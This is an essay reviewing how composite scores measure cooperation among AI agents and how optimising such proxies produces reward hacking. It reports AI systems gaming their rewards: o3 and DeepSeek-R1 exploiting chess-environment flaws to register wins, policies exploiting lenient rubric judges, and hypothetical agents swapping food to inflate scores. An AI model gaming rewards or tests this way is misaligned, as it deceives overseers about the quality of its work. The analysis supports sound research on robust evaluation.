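|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 57.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 90.7% | 38.7% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 48.8% | 91.4% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 | 52.0% | 93.6% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 | 55.0% | 94.4% | 10.8% |

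The equality or over-usage score would mislead a reader who saw it alone. Llama-3-70B is almost level with Claude-3 Opus on equality because its agents divided the catch fairly, but they emptied the lake in the first month. Llama-3-8B is level with Claude-3 Opus on over-usage, although its groups lasted only one month and Claude-3 Opus's lasted nearly seven.

Researchers still use these measures. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) applies the original four to policies that language models write for two apple-gathering games. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) adapts the GovSim measures to groups with a dominant member. It also adds the fraction of the remaining stock that the leader takes, because total over-usage does not show who is responsible. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for long simulations of agent societies, reports inequality and the volume of trade separately. An average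 of the two could give the same score to a society that is equal because nobody trades and to one that trades heavily while a few agents hold most of the wealth.

### How one component pays for another

A weighted sum blurs such cases because its weights are rates of exchange between components. Take the Stability Score, 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict, and suppose that everyone survives. A society with productivity 0.5 and no conflict scores 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55. A society with productivity 0.9 and the maximum of conflict scores 0.45 + 0.3 − 0.2, which is also 0.55. An extra 0.4 of productivity has paid for as much violence as the formula can register. (The actual game never lets everyone survive, but the two scores would be equal at any shared survival rate.)

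Kumar and colleagues state that if one constitution has a higher composite score than another, and no individual measure is worse under it, then it dominates the other. This is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the condition that no measure is worse. When conflict has risen along with productivity, that condition fails and the proposition does not apply.

Multiplying the components is a partial remedy, since a value near zero on one of them then makes the whole score low. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues tried this in the apple game in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026). They trained a model to predict which episodes a chosen social measure would rank higher, and used its predictions as the agents' rewards. When efficiency was the only objective, equality steadily declined in one of the two versions of their method. When the objective was efficiency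 × equality, both versions ended with high equality, without a loss of efficiency.

A product still allows trade-offs, though. Total rewards of (10, 10) and (40, 0) both score 20, because 20 × 1 = 40 × 0.5. A researcher can instead reject any society with conflict above a set limit, such as 0.1, and rank the rest by productivity. High productivity then can't make up for serious conflict, but somebody has to choose the limit.

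The study by Caftory and colleagues, which covers one game with five runs per condition, is better evidence for using separate measures and a composite together than for using either alone. The separate measures showed that equality was falling, and a composite objective corrected the decline. Caftory and colleagues also concede that a fixed scalar may miss some trade-offs.

### One scale from competition to cooperation

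Many scores place agents on a single line from cooperation to competition, which assumes that an agent with more of one has less of the other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The study tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games in 51,906 trials.

The models scored similarly on coordination, strategic depth and competitiveness but differed widely in cooperation. Their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. The coefficient was 0.11 for strategic depth, which reflects how many steps ahead a model reasons about other players. An index of competitiveness ranged from 0.28 to 0.38. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

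If a researcher subtracts competitiveness from cooperation to get a single score, cooperation can move that score by 0.70 and competitiveness by no more than 0.10, so the score mostly reflects the cooperation rate. But converting both to z-scores first would give the small differences in competitiveness, including any noise in them, as much weight as the large differences in cooperation.

Affonso goes further and suggests that cooperation and toughness in bargaining are "orthogonal", or unrelated, but the evidence is thin. In matches between models, demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the pot regardless of how often a model cooperated. However, only 16 models played these matches, and the four that cooperated about 70% of the time were not among them. The two also appear to be linked, since Affonso reports elsewhere that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%, while OpenAI's newest models,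 some of them the least cooperative of all, demanded more.

In a further analysis of the models' behaviour across all the games, the best single underlying scale accounted for 24.8% of the variation and the next for 10.1%. One number would therefore lose about three quarters of the variation, though some of that is presumably noise. But trust, which ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, roughly tracked cooperation, so a composite of those two might be reasonable.

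Shoresh and colleagues found that one rating per model predicted who wins about as well as seven hidden skills did. That is compatible with Affonso's results, which describe how models play, because two agents can win equally often with very different styles.

Affonso's figures need some caution. Nine of the models, including the four most cooperative, completed one trial per condition and faced only fixed strategies, while the other 16 completed five and also played each other. The most and least cooperative models therefore faced different sets of opponents. This probably doesn't explain the gap between them, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had just cooperated. The stated sizes of the two parts of the study also add up to about 57,900 trials, not 51,906.

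An older experiment approached the question from the other side, by varying the incentive along a single scale and watching what the behaviour did. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A player who missed the ball always lost a point. The reward for the player who scored varied from +1, which is ordinary competition, to −1, which penalises both players whenever the ball goes out. Here are six of the nine settings:

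| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

As the reward fell from 1 to 0.5, the number of paddle hits stayed about the same while wall bounces dropped by a quarter. Tampuu and colleagues concluded that the agents' behaviour had changed in a way that the count of hits did not capture. At a reward of −0.5, agents played half as many angled shots off the walls as outright competitors and took almost four times as long to serve. Someone who counted only hits would have thought these agents slightly less cooperative than the competitors.

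Serving time also does not reflect every change. It hardly differs between 0 and −1, although rallies became about 150 times as long. Once scoring brought no reward, the agents had no reason to restart the game and did so only through random actions. Each indicator therefore shows changes in one part of the range but not in another. The averages come from ten test games per setting, with no repeated training runs reported, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

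### What a list leaves undecided

The obvious reply is that a list of measures does not rank anything unless one candidate dominates. In the GovSim table, GPT-4o does. But who comes second? Claude-3 Opus survived longer and more often. GPT-4-turbo caught more, shared more evenly and had less over-usage. A reader who counts columns will prefer GPT-4-turbo by four to two. But the efficiency column is just the gain column divided by 120, so that reader has counted one advantage twice. (The differences are also well within the margins of error, which is easy to forget when counting wins.)

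Readers who need a ranking will therefore apply their own unstated weights to the components, and some researchers state theirs explicitly. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines five GovSim measures into one score. Survival time, survival rate and over-usage each get a weight of 2/8, on the grounds that they bear directly on sustainability, while gain and equality each get 1/8.

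These weights determine which of the two Llama models ranks higher, since the models differ only on equality and over-usage. With both measures expressed as fractions, Llama-3-8B gains 0.047 from its lower over-usage and Llama-3-70B gains 0.042 from its greater equality, so Llama-3-8B scores slightly higher. With equal weights, Llama-3-70B scores 0.03 higher.

A long list of measures also makes it easier to find a favourable result by chance. Suppose a change to some agents has no real effect, and a researcher checks ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one appears to change is about 40%. Lists also tend to grow, because each blind spot gives researchers a reason to add another measure. A researcher can guard against false alarms by naming the main measure in advance, but in doing so concedes part of the case for a single score.

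The other difficulty is that every component is itself a proxy. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) found little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness, and described many of the measures in use as task-specific or subjective. Even the established measures can give worse behaviour a higher score. In a 1,000-step episode, agents that harvest evenly throughout have a sustainability of about 500, while agents that ignore the apples for 900 steps and then strip the map would score about 950.

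Equality can rise because an agent dies. Three agents with 10, 10 and 0 have an equality of 0.67. If the third one dies and the calculation covers only survivors, as it does in *Emergence World*, equality rises to 1.

Sometimes it isn't clear what a component measures. As printed, GovSim's formula for over-usage counts a catch only if one agent takes more than half the stock, which is the most the whole group could safely take. No more than one agent in five can do that in a given month, so over-usage could never exceed 20%. The published figures go up to 47%, so they must have been calculated differently. Affonso's coordination rate includes matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't. Frequent matches in that game show that one player is winning, so they shouldn't count as coordination.

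Many components are also averages, and an average can hide as much as a weighted sum. Affonso reports an overall cooperation rate of 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. In ten-round games, the model cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and stayed above 54% through the ninth. It never cooperated in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

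## The case that optimising a proxy breaks it

A composite score and a list of components can both describe behaviour well as long as nobody acts on them. On the strong reading of Goodhart's law, this changes once somebody trains or selects agents for a high score.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the target. In the paper's basic model, someone who cannot observe the target sets a threshold on the proxy and keeps only the cases above it. The paper analyses a single proxy and states in a footnote, without proof, that several metrics used together behave similarly.

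### Four mechanisms

The *regressional* mechanism arises because an imperfect score is the target plus an error, so choosing cases with high scores also favours cases with large positive errors. A cooperativeness score that counts food transfers will favour generous agents, but also agents that happened to start next to the food.

Suppose the target and the error are independent, and each has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We select cases with a proxy value of 4. The likelihood of a target value g, together with the error 4 − g that it requires, is proportional to

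exp(−(g² + (4 − g)²)/2)

For a proxy value of 4, the sum of squares in the exponent is 16 if the target is 4 and the error is 0, 10 if they are 3 and 1, and 8 if both are 2. The even split is the most likely because it has the smallest sum. The curve is symmetric around g = 2, so the expected target is also 2. In general, the expected target is the proxy value times the target's share of the total variance.

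So the score is twice the expected target, but it is still useful, since a positive score predicts a target above the overall average of 0. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here, the correction is to halve every score, which doesn't change the ranking. When some scores are noisier than others, the correction can change the ranking, because a score from two games should shrink more than a score from a hundred.

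In the *extremal* mechanism, selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the relation between proxy and target. Suppose researchers set the weight on friendly messages after watching agents send up to 20 per game, and these messages helped the agents coordinate. A simple formula that gives the same credit for every message fits only that range. An agent that sends 2,000 gets a hundred times as much credit as one that sends 20, even if its partners can no longer find the useful messages.

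The relation between a proxy and its target can also change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. The Stability Score has a similar limit, because its conflict penalty stops growing after ten aggressive actions.

The *causal* mechanism requires an intervention. Among untrained agents, friendly messages and food transfers may rise together because both come from a disposition to help. Rewarding messages can produce more messages without changing that disposition. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a parallel in reward models, which are trained to predict the answers people prefer. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Optimising against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

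The *adversarial* mechanism involves a second party with goals of its own. For example, two agents rewarded for transfers can keep passing the same unit of food back and forth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism out of its predictions because the models of 2022 were too weak to use such strategies, and it warned that its results might not hold once models could. Models can now use them. When OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win (Maier, Maier and David, *Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025).

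### Why the tails of the error matter

In the normal example, stricter selection keeps raising the expected target, which is 4 when the proxy is 8. Whether this holds elsewhere depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly large values become rare. They become rare extremely fast under a normal distribution, but under a power law, doubling a value only divides its probability by a fixed factor, so huge values still occur.

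Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the expected target grows without limit as the selection threshold rises if the error is independent of the target, large errors become rare faster than under any exponential distribution, and the target has no upper bound. The correlation between score and target within the selected group can still fall to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign". A near-zero correlation among the top models therefore doesn't show that selection has stopped working.

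*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a case in which selecting for higher proxy scores eventually stops helping. The target lies between 0 and 1, and the error has an exponential distribution. However large an exponential error already is, the chance that it exceeds that size by another unit stays the same. Beyond some threshold, raising the minimum proxy score therefore selects larger errors without changing the average target value.

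Selection does harm when the error has a heavy tail and the target doesn't. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the expected target falls back to its average over all cases as selection gets stronger, though moderate selection can help first. Suppose the target is normal with variance 1 and the score is exactly right for 999 agents in 1,000. The remaining agent has found a loophole, such as the endless exchange of food, that adds 10 points to its score. Over all agents, the score and the target correlate at 0.95.

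| Agents selected | Share of all agents | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Score above 1 | 16% | 1.52 |
| Score above 2 | 2.4% | 2.27 |
| Score above 3 | 0.23% | 1.89 |
| Score above 4 | 0.10% | 0.13 |

Past a score of 4, nearly everyone selected has the loophole, and their average target is about the same as anyone else's. (Because this loophole never adds more than 10 points, thresholds well above 10 would start to help again. With a true heavy tail, there is always a larger error to find.)

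Developers often try to prevent this by penalising KL divergence from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose a policy uses a loophole worth 1,000 points once in a million games, and training raises this to one game in a hundred. The average score rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. Shifting a choice between two options from 50:50 to 90:10 produces more than four times as much divergence. The policy behaves as before in the other 99 of every hundred games, so the target need not improve at all.

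A bounded score rules out this unlimited form of the problem, which is a reason to prefer composites built from rates, such as the share of promises kept, over those built from raw counts. Averaging helps less than it does with ordinary noise, because when a sum of heavy-tailed errors is very large, one extreme error usually accounts for most of it. A single component with a loophole can therefore determine which agents rank highest.

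Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found rewards consistent with light ones, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But their reassuring theorems also require errors to be independent of the target, and they doubt that real errors are. Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tails of the error or predict where optimisation starts to do harm. They call the harmful case a "plausible default" and want a limit on optimisation. Their point about prediction is sound for anyone who cannot measure the target. But calling the harmful case the default is a judgement, because ignorance about a tail is not evidence that it is heavy.

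### When are two rewards safe to exchange?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, avoid assumptions about tails. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected total reward, with later rewards possibly counting for less. In words, some change of policy improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

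The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot has to pick a fixed set of rooms, the proxy is unhackable, because changing the set never raises the proxy's total while lowering the owner's.

If the robot can act at random, one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but be worse for the owner. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 1 on the proxy and 2 for the owner. Cleaning the whole house with probability 0.6, and otherwise nothing, earns an average of 1.2 on the proxy but only 1.8 for the owner. Any probability between a half and two thirds produces the same reversal, because cleaning the attic and kitchen is halfway up the proxy's range but two thirds of the way up the owner's. To rule out every such reversal, each policy must be equally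 far up both rewards' ranges, which makes the proxy the target on a different scale.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for finitely many states and actions and rewards that don't depend on earlier history. If an agent may use any stationary policy (one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), including random ones, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if the agent may use only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. But if the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true reward's.

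### The cheapest component

The robot's proxy is a weighted sum that gives the kitchen a weight of zero. Equal weights can also fail. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable for a robot with fixed choices. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the proxy scores cleaning the first two rooms higher than cleaning the third alone, although the first two are worth only 2.5 together.

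A composite also gives the optimiser several ways to earn the same point. Suppose a cooperativeness score awards 0.2 points for a friendly message, which takes one unit of effort, and 0.5 points for a transfer of food, which takes five. With ten units of effort, an agent can earn 2 points by sending messages or 1 point by transferring food. An agent that maximises the score will send ten messages and transfer no food, even if the target depends only on food transfers.

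In general, effort goes first to the component with the highest ratio of weight to cost, wᵢ/cᵢ. This ratio does not include the component's importance to the target. Raising the weight on transfers above 1 would fix the example, but whoever set the weights would have to know what each action costs the agent, and those costs change as the agent learns. All the effort can therefore go to the wrong component even when the weights match importance perfectly.

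Limited effort also makes the error depend on the target, because time spent on messages is time not spent on sharing. Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out the normal case with such a dependence. If the target has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, selecting cases far above a high threshold m gives an expected target of about

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They assume that the target varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so a proxy value of 4 implies an expected target of −1. In this case, selecting for a higher proxy value lowers the expected target, even without heavy tails.

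*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same problem to compression. People want answers that are truthful, safe and useful, but training reduces these qualities to one score, so very different answers can score the same. The optimiser then drifts towards whatever is easiest to produce, such as length or a deferential tone. This account is a hypothesis that organises many earlier findings. It fits weighted sums especially well because the formula shows exactly which behaviours can replace each other.

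Optimising a proxy can also remove behaviour that its formula leaves out. Under the constitutions that Kumar and colleagues evolved, messages and gifts, which the Stability Score does not directly reward, fell to 0.9% of actions. That may have been harmless, but the search would also have removed them if they had mattered to the target but not to the score.

### How much gain the data can support

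One option is to optimise a proxy only as far as its quality justifies. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calculates this limit for proxies derived from preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with the better one labelled.

In their model, every possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The dataset contains M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the trained policy may have a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that ignores rewards. The gain in expected gold reward is then at most

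σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where log is the natural logarithm.

Each term in the minimum is a separate limit. With a KL divergence of 2, the policy can gain at most 2σ, even with unlimited data. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy can do no better than average on responses that were not compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant, and the best of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The limit is about 3.9σ if pM is 1,000, and about 5.4σ with a thousand times as much data.

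Aouad and colleagues also prove that this limit is roughly the best possible, since for some choice of comparisons, starting policy and proxy, an optimised policy achieves a gain of the same order. They advise letting K grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks optimising errors in the proxy.

The theorem caps the gain but doesn't prove that the gold reward ever falls. The proof's proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so it already includes the correction from Bayes' rule. For any policy that uses the same data, the average proxy reward equals the average gold reward. Optimising this proxy harder therefore never lowers the average gold reward, but real reward models don't have this guarantee.

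To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and trained smaller reward models on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each smaller model, they selected its highest-scoring response from up to 8,192 candidates and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any number of candidates. With the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. It also involved no policy training or human judges.

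The model leaves out heavy tails and agents that manipulate the score. It also doesn't cover composites whose weights are hand-picked rather than learned from comparisons. For those composites, more games can make the components more precise but don't correct the weights.

### Observing, choosing and training

None of these theorems shows that every proxy fails in use. Skalse and colleagues note that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", because a harmful change of policy may exist without any training run finding it. Their definition also ignores the size of the harm, so the robot's owner losing 0.2 out of a possible 3 counts the same as losing everything. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability condition "clearly too restrictive" and argues for a definition that sets a threshold for acceptable true reward.

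A much weaker guarantee may also be enough for a developer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired by its method is unhackable relative to just two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for that proxy. This rules out the case in which the optimised policy scores higher than the reference on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The guarantee does not cover other policies, including any that arise earlier in training.

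Limited optimisation can be better than none. In the loophole example, selecting the top 2.4% of agents gave an average target value of 2.27, and the average fell only when selection was stricter.

Defenders of composites can add that many scores only describe behaviour. If researchers change nothing in response to a score, they aren't optimising it, so none of the four mechanisms starts, although training on the score can set off all four.

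But developers often use scores to choose which model to release. Choosing among finished models doesn't change how any of them behaves, so the causal mechanism stays out of play. The regressional and extremal mechanisms need only selection. If a developer takes the highest-scoring of N models, the KL divergence between that choice and a random pick is, by a standard formula,

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 0.19 for two models, 1.4 for ten and 3.6 for a hundred. (This measures pressure on the choice of model, so it isn't comparable with a KL divergence between two policies' actions.)

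In the loophole example, picking the highest scorer from a larger group can lower the expected target, even though no agent was trained on the score. The highest scorer of 10 agents has an expected target of about 1.5, and the highest scorer of 100 has about 2.3. For 1,000 agents, it drops to about 1.4, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has the loophole and gets the highest score.

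El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for errors with thick tails. If proxy and target correlate at 0.9, selecting less than about the top half may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be stricter than necessary. In the loophole example, it would limit selection to about the top third, although selecting a much smaller fraction still helped. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula suggests that proxy and target stay positively correlated down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. A developer who knows only the correlation can't tell which of these limits applies.

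The defence is therefore reasonable when a developer uses the score once, to choose among a few finished models whose makers didn't know about it. It is weaker if the makers did know, since they could tune their models to the score beforehand. It is also weaker if developers build each new model from the previous best scorer and keep whatever raised the score, because that is a slow training process even if no algorithm receives the score as a reward. Kumar and colleagues' search for a constitution worked this way, without training any model on the Stability Score.

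## Does agreement early in training last?

Theory shows that optimisation can separate a proxy from its target, but not how often or how soon this happens in practice. Experimenters can find out by measuring both repeatedly while a model trains. This takes a lot of work when the target is human judgement, because people have to grade new answers at every checkpoint.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the cost by replacing the human graders with a reward model, whose scores served as the gold reward. This gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It compared pairs of answers from a language model, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict the results. These smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were the proxies. The researchers then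 optimised the language model against one proxy at a time and tracked the gold reward throughout.

### A curve with a peak

At first both rewards rose. Then the gold reward levelled off and fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the gold reward with

R = d(a − b·log d)

where R is the gain over the starting policy, d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy.

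The slope of this curve is a − b − b·log d. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the gold reward peaks at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

The gain returns to zero when log d = a/b, which is always about 2.72 times as far out as the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.25 (round numbers, for illustration), the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 3.0 |
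| 10 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 3.1 |
| 55 | 3,025 | −0.1 |

The proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress through all six rows.

The curve has the same shape for every a and b when distance is measured in multiples of the peak distance. At x times the peak distance, the policy has a fraction x(1 − log x) of the largest possible gain. That is 85% at half the peak distance and 61% at twice it, so stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor.

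The constant a hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while larger proxies had a smaller b. A small change in b can move the peak a long way. In the example, reducing b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from about 20 to about 55 and more than doubles its height.

The formula can't show that early agreement is universal, because it assumes early agreement: for any positive b, the curve rises steeply from zero. The researchers also say that the formula probably fails near the starting point. The design favoured early agreement too. The proxies were trained on the gold model's verdicts on the language model's own answers, so they were most reliable on the kind of answer it gave before optimisation changed its behaviour, an advantage that a hand-written score doesn't have.

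The study also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The fitted curve for this method was R = d(a − b·d), which peaks at d = a/2b. The researchers chose this form using data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later tested n up to 60,000. But n = 60,000 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 10. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so knowing what distance is safe for one method gives little indication of what is safe for another.

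### Without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

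Under loose limits on KL divergence, most runs of the largest model performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The 2022 formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall in performance is better established than the exact formula.

The two studies disagree about whether the size of the trained model matters. In the 2022 study, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest held up better. Both results could be right, because in DPO one network is both the policy and, implicitly, the reward model, so a larger policy may also be a better proxy.

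### Training on rubrics

Many developers now train language models with *rubrics*, which are lists of weighted criteria for a particular prompt, such as "mentions the maximum dose". A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted average of these marks, so it is a composite score.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they tested the model on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers as the proxy judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them as the gold judge. The gold judge cost about 20 times as much, so developers tend to train on the cheaper one.

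The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy climbed to 72%. The scores diverged more sharply in a parallel run on science questions, where the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

The gap between the medical scores was already 29 points before it widened to 44, so the proxy judge had been too generous even while the scores moved together. Yang and colleagues base their argument on how the scores moved, because a fixed bias in one judge would shift its curve up or down without making the two curves diverge. They acknowledge that the gold judge's errors could change as the policy changes.

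They also tried to limit the fall by dropping a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. On science questions, this reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 18.0 with 30% dropped and 16.4 with 50% dropped. The peak came at about the same time and was only slightly higher.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), using the same settings for both. They compared the judges with a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

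Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. They defined the *exploitation rate* as the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

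In the weak judge's science run, the panel already rejected nearly two thirds of the newly credited criteria at the first checkpoint, even though the panel's overall score for the policy was still improving. The kinds of error also stayed much the same throughout training. In each run, the judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied the required content, or was roughly on topic. The divergence could therefore grow without the policy finding a new kind of exploit, as long as the policy produced more of what the judge already misgraded.

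HealthBench provided a separate check on the medical runs. Under the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong judge it was still rising at the last checkpoint.

These figures allow a loose test of the 2022 curve. In that study, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty. If it did so here too, d at step 450 was 2.25 times its value at the peak, and the curve predicts that the policy would have lost 57% of its gain. It lost only 25%, though the training algorithm and the gold measure were also different.

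### A break that depends on the gold measure

The strong judge seems to solve the problem only if one accepts the rubric as the target. Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the three panel models, without showing them the rubric, to compare answers from before and after training. For the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

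On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. This may be because about 90% of the total rubric weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not train a model on reweighted rubrics.

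A researcher who used the panel with the rubric as the gold reward would report that agreement lasted, while one who used the panel without the rubric would report that training had made the model worse. HealthBench can't show which conclusion is right, because it is also a set of rubrics, with 76% of its weight on content that should be present.

### Planted biases

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which flaws a judge has or when the model begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaws themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

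proxy = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean score comes from an ordinary judge. The bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific layout.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, with one bias at a time. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the proxy and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. Because any threshold is debatable, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

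Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It never appeared in the other two (blessings in instruction-following and the layout in medicine). Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced those features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, and that longer training might have changed this.

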